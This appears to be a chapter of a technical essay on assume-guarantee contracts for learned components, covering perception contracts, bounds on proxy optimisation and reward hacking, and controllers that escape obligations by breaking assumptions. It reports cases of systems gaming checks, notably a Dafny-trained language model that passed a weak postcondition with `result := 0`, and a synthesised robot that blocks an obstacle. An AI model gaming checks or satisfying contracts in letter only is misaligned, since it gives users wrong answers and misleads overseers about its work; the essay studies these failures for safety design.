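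De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, finds two problems in the Ariane case. The environment did something the designers hadn't anticipated, and knowledge that the Ariane 4 engineers had was lost in the move to Ariane 5. A written contract helps mostly with lost knowledge. For a neural network, the knowledge often doesn't exist to begin with. The largest 16-bit integer is easy to look up, but someone has to find out by experiment how much glare a network will tolerate, because nobody can work that out from its weights.

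### Perception contracts

Perception contracts combine such experiments with a proof about the rest of the system. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory and applies it to a lane-following car and a farm robot that drives between crop rows. The definition here follows *Refining Perception Contracts*.

Let x be the true state of the vehicle, c the conditions (such as lighting and fog), and h(x, c) the estimate that the perception software produces. The contract is a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of allowed estimates. It applies to a named set C of conditions and a named set X of states, and it has to meet two requirements:

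- **Conformance:** for every x in X and every c in C, the real estimate h(x, c) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from the permitted starting states, the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives at each step.

The assumption is that the state lies in X and the conditions lie in C, and the guarantee is that the estimate lies in M(x). If both requirements hold, and X contains every state that the vehicle can reach, the real system is safe. The proof is by induction over time steps. The vehicle starts in a permitted state. At each step, conformance ensures that the real estimate is one of the allowed ones, so the vehicle moves to a state that the correctness proof already covers. Needing the reachable states in advance does not make the argument circular, because a crude overestimate of them is enough.

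M has to be large enough to contain what the network does and small enough for the controller to handle. The allowed error can vary with the state. Astorga and colleagues note that a car centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only M, the controller and a model of the vehicle, all of which they can write as formulas. Conformance also involves the camera, so they cannot prove it, as was the case for TaxiNet. Astorga and colleagues explain that no formal specification exists of which images correspond to which true state. Engineers instead test conformance on images for which they know the true state, and report the share of estimates that fall inside M(x), with a statistical margin that depends on the number of samples. The safety proof, however, requires that share to be 100%.

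### Narrowing the conditions until the proof works

*Refining Perception Contracts* introduces an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for M and C together. It needs a nominal condition, such as normal daylight, in which the system is safe from at least one starting state. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample states and conditions, run the real perception software on the resulting images, and fit M to its estimates. Ordinary regression gives the centre of M(x), and quantile regression gives a radius that takes in a chosen share of the samples.
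2. Calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach if it received any estimate that M allows.
3. If this set always stays within the safe region, accept those starting states.
4. If at some moment the whole set lies outside the safe region, report a counterexample.
5. If only part of it lies outside, split the starting states into two groups, remove the conditions in which the estimates were furthest from the truth, refit M, and return to step 2.

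DaRePC always finishes if the fitted contracts converge on the software's real behaviour as the conditions narrow, and if the system meets or breaks the safety requirement by some margin. It assumes more every time it removes a condition, so its rounds aren't refinements in the contract sense, although its developers call them that.

In the first study, an aircraft lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and heading. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends or abandon the landing. The researchers ran the actual perception code on simulated images, varying the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, DaRePC produced a contract and a set of lighting conditions for which the correctness proof succeeded.

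That set has an irregular shape. DaRePC removed much of the range where the ambient light was very dim or very bright. It also removed a patch where the ambient light was close to normal and the sun angle was roughly 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles in dimmer ambient light, the sun made up for the missing light and the software worked well. An engineer who wrote "ambient light of at least 0.6" (normal is 1.0) would have included the patch with glare and excluded much of the dimmer patch where the software worked.

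In the second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation with varying fog and light. Its perception software was so sensitive that the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance, compared with 90% for the aircraft.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of narrowing | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
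| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe flights in the removed conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The bottom two rows are good evidence that DaRePC drew the boundary in roughly the right place, but they don't prove that the system is safe. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing, so the proof's premise was false for the simulated system. All 30 landings were safe anyway, though one left the set of states calculated in the proof. Even with no failures in 30 landings, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

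The two conformance figures for each vehicle differ because they come from different distributions of states and conditions. Conformance was higher during the flights, but a different mix of flights could lower it. *Refining Perception Contracts* acknowledges that the method's guarantees are meaningful only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. The published landing contract also covers only two properties of the light. Anything else the simulator kept constant is also part of the assumption, even if unwritten.

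Later work relaxes some of these limits. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025), look for the conditions under which a landing system remains stable, and test the method on Google Earth images as well as rendered ones. A finite list of parameters must still describe those conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that validates the verified model in the system's operating environment. Engineers can therefore test the catch-all clause, which may matter more than a tighter proof.

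### From the estimate back to the truth

A perception contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know while it is moving. An inverse perception contract instead maps the estimate to a set that should contain the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce these sets for a drone that has to find its landing pad by camera. Training penalised both sets that missed the true state and large sets, since a set containing every possible position would never be wrong but would be useless.

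The drone landed only if the set fitted inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm, and otherwise moved and measured again. A real drone landed safely in all 10 trials. When the researchers replaced the learned sets with tiny ones centred on each estimate, so that the drone always acted on its first measurement, it landed safely in 1 of 10 trials.

The sets missed the true value in 0.19% of measurements under the training configuration. Sun and colleagues then increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, which delayed the images, and the rate rose to 11.05% with the same drone and learned network. The buffer size was therefore part of the assumption, and an engineer who reused the network with another camera configuration could repeat the Ariane mistake on a smaller scale.

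### The cost of narrow assumptions

Narrower assumptions make a guarantee easier to keep. In a side test of the landing contract, the researchers took 80,000 stored samples and removed those with the worst lighting in six rounds, which left 62,638. The contract became tighter, yet the share of estimates inside it rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. The guarantee also depends on the starting states. The landing contract succeeded for approaches that begin inside a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, but DaRePC found a counterexample when the box was 30 m long and 40 m high.

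Suppose a narrow contract applies 60% of the time and the component keeps it in 99.9% of those cases, while a wide contract applies 95% of the time and the component keeps it in 99% of those cases. The wide contract yields a good estimate under guarantee about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the narrow one, but it also fails without warning about 0.95% of the time, compared with 0.06%. The narrow contract is therefore safer if the system can detect when the assumption fails and has a sensible fallback for the other 40% of the time. Otherwise, the narrow contract only moves most of the risk outside the guarantee.

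A team under pressure to raise its conformance rate can also drop difficult conditions from the contract instead of improving the network. DaRePC at least reports the conditions that remain, and a buyer can set the required ones before anyone fits the contract. An operator who needs to land in ordinary daylight with a low sun would have to reject the landing contract that DaRePC found, however reliably the software satisfies it.

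## Writing clauses that limit how far proxy optimisation can stray

The landing contract's conformance rate applied to only one mix of flights, and training is meant to change that mix. A component that maximises a proxy moves towards whatever scores well, including behaviour too rare for anyone to notice in testing. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of inputs and behaviour on which engineers checked the proxy and the contract. *Optimisation pressure* is how far training or selection moves the component away from that distribution towards higher scores.

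Several results, mostly from reinforcement learning, bound how much true value a component can lose by optimising a proxy. None of them is stated as a contract, but their conditions can serve as assumptions and guarantees. This reading combines two literatures, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

### An error bound on every allowed output

Suppose a car's learned planner generates possible paths and the car drives the one with the highest score. Let V(x) be the true value of path x and U(x) its proxy score. The strictest clause requires that U and V differ by at most ε on every path in an allowed set S, and that the planner choose only from S. The chosen path is then at most 2ε worse than the best path in S.

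To prove this, let x be the path in S with the highest score and y the path in S with the highest true value. Then:

V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x has the highest score. The loss can reach 2ε if the proxy underrates the best path by ε and overrates a worse one by ε. By the same reasoning, if a new path in S scores more than 2ε above the old one, its true value is also higher, which gives a rule for accepting updates.

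This bound holds however hard anyone optimises, because the proxy's error is at most ε everywhere in S. But it can fail if the planner can choose even one unchecked path. Suppose no checked path scores above 1, but an unchecked path across a pavement scores 1.2 because it is short and smooth. The planner then chooses that path every time, and the clause doesn't limit how bad it is. In the contract, the error bound is an assumption about the proxy, and staying inside S is a guarantee that a hand-written filter on the planner's output can enforce.

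The clause suits a component with few possible outputs. It rarely suits one that produces text or acts over many steps, because nobody can check every possibility. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful bound ε exists.

A designer might want the stronger property that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and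 the bedroom, none of the eight possible choices of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic still has a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has an average proxy score of only 0.5 but an average true reward of 1.5. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can vary its policy slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. The result still holds if the robot is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

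With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, provided that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to an earlier one. A contract could therefore make a proxy unhackable by limiting the component to a fixed list of policies. However, the existence proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designers don't have. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for components that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and limiting those components to a finite list of policies doesn't help.

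Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it treats a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one. It also counts excellent behaviour that gets a low score, even though training is unlikely to find it. The 2ε clause is more practical because it allows reversals but limits the loss they cause.

### Limiting how much likelier a failure can become

When there are too many outputs to check, engineers test a sample. Let p(x) be the probability that the planner produces path x under the reference distribution, before optimisation, and let q(x) be the probability afterwards. Suppose the probability of a dangerous path under p is δ. If q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for every path, summing over the dangerous paths shows that their total probability after optimisation is at most Bδ. The tested failure rate δ is the assumption, and the limit B on the density ratio q/p is the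 guarantee.

Best-of-n selection makes this easy to calculate. The planner draws n paths independently and the car drives the one with the highest score. A path can win only if it is among the draws, which has probability at most n·p(x), so B = n. If the dangerous paths score highest, the car drives one whenever at least one is among the draws, so the failure probability is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.001:

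| Draws (n) | Limit from the clause (nδ) | Failures if they score highest | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 5.91 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of change that averages log(q/p) over the new distribution. The values come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) quotes as an upper limit for best-of-n. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2 to the divergence but multiplies the failures by almost ten, until they make up most of the output.

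The failure rate would stay at 0.1% for any n if dangerous paths scored no better than others, but a proxy that leaves out the danger may reward whatever makes a path dangerous. To keep failures below 1% at n = 1,000 in the worst case, designers therefore need a reference rate of about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than in the example.

Capping n is the simplest way to enforce the clause. Two papers on language models try to keep more of the benefit of selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the amount of selection beyond which the true reward starts to fall. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) confirms that large n can lead to reward hacking and adds a penalty for candidates that are unlikely under the reference model.

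Best-of-n can return only outputs the reference planner can already produce, but training has no such built-in limit and gives no obvious value for B. A standard approximation, used by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, treats training with a KL penalty as multiplying each output's probability by e^(βU(x)) and rescaling, where U(x) is the output's score and β is the optimisation pressure. If scores range from 0 to 1, B is at most about 150 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10.

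They analyse a model whose outputs are almost all good. Suppose that 0.1% are bad, and that the proxy scores good outputs 0 and bad ones 1, while their true values are 0 and −1. The proxy's mean squared error on samples from the original model is only 0.004. But after training at β = 5, about 13% of outputs are bad, and at β = 10 about 96% are.

Human labels could correct the proxy, but a random sample of outputs contains few bad ones. Suppose 1,000 different bad outputs make up the 0.1%, and each label corrects only one output's score. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even 1.8 million labelled samples from the original model would, with 95% probability, leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 20,000 are enough if the samples come from a distribution they call the envelope. It gives each output the highest probability it could have after training on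 any reward within a chosen distance of the proxy, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Samples from the envelope therefore include more of the outputs that training might favour.

Real corrections usually carry over to similar outputs, so the practical difference is probably smaller. But in experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, reward hacking persisted with labels from the original model and decreased with labels from the envelope. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the proxy, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically can't verify this.

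### Why a KL penalty is a weaker guarantee

Developers of language models often penalise KL divergence during training to keep the new model close to the old one. This limits the average log density ratio between the two models, but the ratio for a particular output can still be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this matters when the proxy's error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

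Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an output by more than t is 1/t³. It then overrates one output in a trillion by more than 10,000. If training raises the frequency of these outputs to one in a thousand and otherwise leaves relative frequencies unchanged, the average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02, far below the 1.40 for the best of ten draws. If the error is unrelated to true value, the component hasn't improved. A cap on the density ratio would have prevented this, because training made these outputs a billion times more likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed error, the score can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

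More encouragingly, they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

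This is moderately reassuring for those two models, although Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. A contract can also remove heavy tails by capping the score, but this rules out only the most extreme case. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, scores never exceed 1, yet 96% of the trained model's outputs are still bad.

### A clause based on correlation

Designers often know only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a few automated cars that help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But when the researchers trained the automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps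 waited indefinitely.

In their definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The proxy may be completely wrong elsewhere, so the clause also has to limit how far the component moves from the reference. Let ν be the share of time that the reference policy spends on each combination of state and action, and μ the share for the new policy, with later steps counting for less in both. The measure of change is the chi-squared divergence:

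χ² = Σ (μ − ν)²/ν

It is large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did. In the heavy-tailed example it is about one million, although the KL divergence is 0.02.

Now measure both rewards as differences from their reference averages, in reference standard deviations. Call the resulting true reward Z and the resulting proxy Y. Let T and G be the averages of Z and Y under the new policy, so T is the true gain and G the proxy gain. The bound takes four steps:

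1. Let D = Y − rZ. Under the reference policy, D has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, the average of D is G − rT. Because the reference average is 0, this equals Σ (μ − ν)D.
3. Write each term of that sum as (√ν·D) × ((μ − ν)/√ν). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the product of the root sums of squares, so G − rT ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²).
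4. Rearranging gives T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least +0.5 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the component may be worse than the reference even though its proxy score has improved by one standard deviation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the result. They consider every true reward with the stated correlation and find the worst one for a given policy, which gives T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²). With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the two floors compare as follows:

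| χ² | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Floor from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Both floors reach zero at the same point, beyond which the component could become worse than the reference. The newer formula matters mostly for small changes, where it gives a higher floor.

Read as contract clauses, the three kinds of bound divide up like this:

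| Clause | Assumption | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on every output | The proxy is within ε of the true value throughout S | The component chooses only from S | It loses at most 2ε |
| Density ratio | Failures have probability at most δ under the reference distribution | No output becomes more than B times likelier | Failures have probability at most Bδ |
| Correlation | The correlation is at least r on reference behaviour | χ² stays below a cap, the proxy gain is at least G, and the component does nothing that the reference policy never did | The true gain stays above the floor |

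These assumptions are broader than those in an ordinary contract, because they describe the proxy as well as the component's surroundings. The guarantees also depend on the surroundings. For example, other drivers as well as the car's own policy affect how much time it spends in each situation, so a cap on χ² measured in one town may not hold in another, even without retraining.

Underestimating r is safe because it only lowers the floor, but overestimating it is unsafe. At χ² = 2 and G = 1, a designer who assumes r = 0.8 expects a true gain of at least 0.19. If the correlation is really 0.6, Laidlaw and colleagues' floor is −0.22.

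The clause can also set the number of draws in best-of-n. With continuous scores, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are normally distributed and r = 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' floor peaks at about +0.45 with five or six draws and is negative from 22 draws onward. The floor can be very pessimistic. If the proxy and the true value were jointly normal, a hundred draws would bring a true gain of about 2.0, but the floor is −2.1. A designer who caps n at six gives up that possible gain for a bound that doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed.

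### What happened when researchers trained with these limits

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. Besides traffic, they used a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown levels, simulated insulin treatment, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, they trained a component on a proxy, with and without limits on how far it could move from a reference policy. To estimate χ², they trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

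The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

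In all five settings, training without a limit ended below the reference policy, while training with the χ² penalty ended above it. The insulin results show why the contract should limit the states a component reaches as well as its individual actions. The proxy rewarded lower spending on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for a model that acts over many steps.

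The table probably overstates how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each setting, and finding it required the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was only a larger reward model, which they found could also be hacked with enough optimisation. They also prove that in some environments the floor can never rise above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both the proxy and the true reward. In those environments, designers can use the clause to rule out harm but not to show an improvement.

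Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five settings to maximise their own floor. These policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and competitive true rewards. Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It shows which weights would hurt the policy most, and so which parts of the proxy need attention. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

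Neither floor applies to behaviour that the reference policy never showed, because a correlation measured on reference behaviour puts no limit on the reward there. Liu and colleagues found that some policies trained with the earlier method still strayed into such behaviour because its discriminator had not trained for long enough, and that longer training reduced the problem considerably. They detected no straying in the pandemic and insulin settings, but warn that the discriminator may have missed it. The evidence for this guarantee therefore comes from another learned component, which can also fail. Their worst-case figures also exclude the runs that strayed, which have no floor.

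There is also no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This is a reasonable way to tune training, but it doesn't measure the correlation, so a contract that quotes a floor based on the chosen r relies on an unsupported assumption.

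### An earlier approach: stopping in time

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often harder optimisation of a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated many small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated the first as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the second to make ten proxies. They then optimised every proxy at increasing pressure. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop in true reward after the initial rise. This shows that the pattern doesn't need unusual circumstances, but since the rewards were random, the figure doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed proxy fails.

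Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward at first and later lower it, for a geometric reason. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and any reward increases steadily in one direction across it. Optimisation starts inside and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

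This leads to a stopping rule if the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. As long as the proxy rises at more than sin θ times its maximum possible rate, the direction of movement is within 90° − θ of the proxy and therefore within 90° of the true reward, so the true reward must still be rising. Training stops once the rate drops below that level, because some true reward consistent with the assumption could then fall. With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

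In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a stronger assumption than the correlation clause does, because the angle compares the two rewards over all possible policies, while r describes only what the reference policy does. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may offer no protection.

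### When the component is highly capable

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designers' preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider proxies that score only the outcome and not how the agent brings it about. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score. Under their assumptions, a safe proxy needs at least this many bits:

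(1/a) × d(v, w)

Here a is the chance, averaged over environments, that the agent can bring about even the most attainable outcome. The safety threshold is v, and w is roughly the value that results from maximising an arbitrary goal. The function d is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and a of one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many training sets. Marklund and colleagues expect far more. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove unattainable. For d to reach even one terabyte with the same threshold, w would have to be around one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Such a small w may be right if almost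 every possible arrangement of the world is uninhabitable, but that is an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful largely because they generalise. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays enormous, because a group of similar outcomes may be about as hard to reach as one of its members. They leave other forms of generalisation for future work, so the result is a serious warning about unlimited optimisation but does not prove that every practical proxy fails.

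Goldilocks' Law, a positive result proved in the same paper, states that even a proxy with very little information can beat the best policy chosen without any information. This holds if the optimisation pressure is low enough and some of the policies that look equally good without information turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them, so a designer still needs a measured quantity, such as a failure rate or a correlation, to decide where optimisation should stop.

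## Preventing the component from meeting its contract in letter only

Designers can use a failure rate or a correlation to decide when to stop training on some other score. They can also train on the contract itself, by rewarding the component whenever it passes the conformance check. The check is then another proxy, and a component may pass it without doing what the designers want, like the taxiing network that meets the weakest requirement without using its camera.

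Let W be the set of behaviours that the designers would accept. Behaviours inside the saturated guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, but outside W meet the contract in letter only. A pass-or-fail check scores these the same as good behaviours, so training tends to settle on whichever passing behaviour is easiest to find. Returning a constant or obstructing somebody is often easier than doing the task.

### Making the assumption false

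*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners to win a match, assuming no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes, since the assumption is then false and the promise no longer applies.

Their subject is reactive synthesis, in which a tool automatically builds a controller that satisfies a formula of the form "A implies G". This involves no training, but the tool accepts anything that satisfies the formula, so it can run into the same loophole. In their formal example, a controller receives requests and issues grants:

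- **Assumption:** requests never stop coming for good, and after each request no further request arrives before a grant.
- **Guarantee:** every request gets a grant at the next step.

The obvious solution is to grant each request at once, but a controller that never grants anything also satisfies the formula. After the first request, the environment must violate the assumption, either by sending another request, which breaks the rule against repeating, or by staying silent forever, which breaks the rule that requests keep coming.

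Bloem and colleagues compare two ways of ranking the possible outcomes, where a higher number is better:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Ranking that favours the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 |
| Assumption holds, guarantee fails | 0 | 0 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee fails | 1 | 1 |

The second ranking also serves their goal that a system should do its best after a violation. They intend the numbers only as an order of preference, but suppose we treat them as rewards for a component that can break the assumption at any time and that meets its guarantee in 90% of the cases where it tries. Under the plain implication, trying earns 0.9 on average and breaking the assumption earns 1. Under the second ranking, trying earns 1.8 and breaking the assumption from the start earns 1. However, the component earns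 1.9 if it tries first and breaks the assumption only when it is about to fail, as the coach does by waiting until the last few minutes.

To remove that incentive, the trainer would have to withhold reward when the component itself caused the assumption to fail. This requires determining what caused the failure, which the formula "A implies G" doesn't record.

A pass rate can also conceal this effect. Suppose before training the assumption holds in 90% of runs, and the component meets its guarantee in 80% of those. If every run in which the assumption fails counts as a success, the pass rate is 82%. After training, the assumption holds in only half of runs, and the component meets its guarantee in 70% of those. The pass rate has risen to 85%, although the component meets its guarantee less often when the assumption holds, and its surroundings break the assumption five times as often.

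### What the remedies cost

The partial safeguard mentioned earlier, restricting assumptions to the component's inputs, would exclude the request-and-grant contract because its assumption refers to grants. The safeguard doesn't help when the component can influence its own inputs, as in an example from *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019).

A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze three cells wide and two cells high. Walls block vertical movement in the left and right columns, so both must use the middle column to change rows. The robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two corners, so it always eventually leaves the middle column. This assumption concerns only the obstacle's position, which is an input to the robot.

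Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool. In the resulting strategy, the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't start moving at once, the robot parks in the middle passage. Either way, the obstacle can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot's strategy counts as correct. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

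The formulas in both examples belong to a class called GR(1), for which synthesis is comparatively fast. GR(1) tools usually apply a stricter reading of "A implies G" to *safety* properties, which a system breaks at an identifiable moment. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the controller that never grants, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, when the environment hasn't yet broken a safety assumption. But if the designers relax the guarantee to "every request eventually gets a grant", the same controller passes again. The guarantee is now a *liveness* property, which requires something to happen sooner or later, so there is no particular moment at which the grant is overdue.

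Bloem and colleagues also describe three stronger conditions from earlier research:

| Condition | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | The system makes the assumption impossible only where every system that achieves the guarantee would have to | It still permits sabotage where the guarantee depends on it |
| Assumption-preserving | The system never prevents the environment from meeting the assumption | No solution may remain if the guarantee depends on blocking the environment |
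| Assumption compatibility | The environment can meet the assumption whatever the system does | It rejects many contracts that have good solutions |

Assumption compatibility is the easiest condition to use, because designers can check it before building anything. They swap the roles of system and environment and ask whether the environment has a strategy that always meets the assumption. If it does, every system the tool builds is assumption-preserving. Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. It rejects both example contracts, even though each has a sensible solution, because a controller that never grants can keep any environment from meeting the assumption, and a parked robot can do the same to any obstacle.

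Majumdar and colleagues instead require the strategy to leave the environment, at every point in every run, some way to meet its liveness assumptions. They call such a strategy *non-conflicting*. In the maze, their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the obstacle to reach its corner and then drives to its own. The added computation is modest. The algorithm needs four nested loops of set calculations where the usual one needs three, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

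The requirement is harder to apply to a learned component because it depends on what could have happened as well as what did. If the obstacle never went near its corner in a logged run, an engineer can't tell from the log whether the robot would have let it through. Majumdar and colleagues give a small example in which a non-conflicting strategy and a conflicting one can produce the same run. No rule about single runs can therefore express the requirement, and a reward that scores each run separately can't enforce it exactly. A team with a simulator could approximate it by pausing runs at random points, handing control of the environment to a planner that tries to meet the assumption, and counting how often the planner succeeds.

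### A guarantee too weak to express the task

Even if the assumption always holds, the guarantee may leave out most of the task. Several recent experiments used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that code meets its contract for every permitted input. A *requires* clause states the assumption, and an *ensures* clause, or postcondition, states the guarantee.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs for given contracts. The model earned a reward when the verifier accepted its program and a partial reward when the program compiled but the proof failed. It earned nothing if it changed the contract or used commands that switch verification off. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Because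 this average includes partial rewards, the share of programs that the verifier accepted may have been lower.

Tan examined the programs that the training run had logged for five held-out tasks. They had become shorter and more alike during training. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`, which the verifier correctly accepted. In a task about the area of a farm, the contract contained a helper function that computed the required answer, a·b − a − b + 1, and the model's program just called that function.

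The Cowbell program gives its user wrong answers, whereas the farm program gives right ones and would satisfy someone who only wanted the area. The farm program instead undermines training, because the model was rewarded without learning how to solve the problem.

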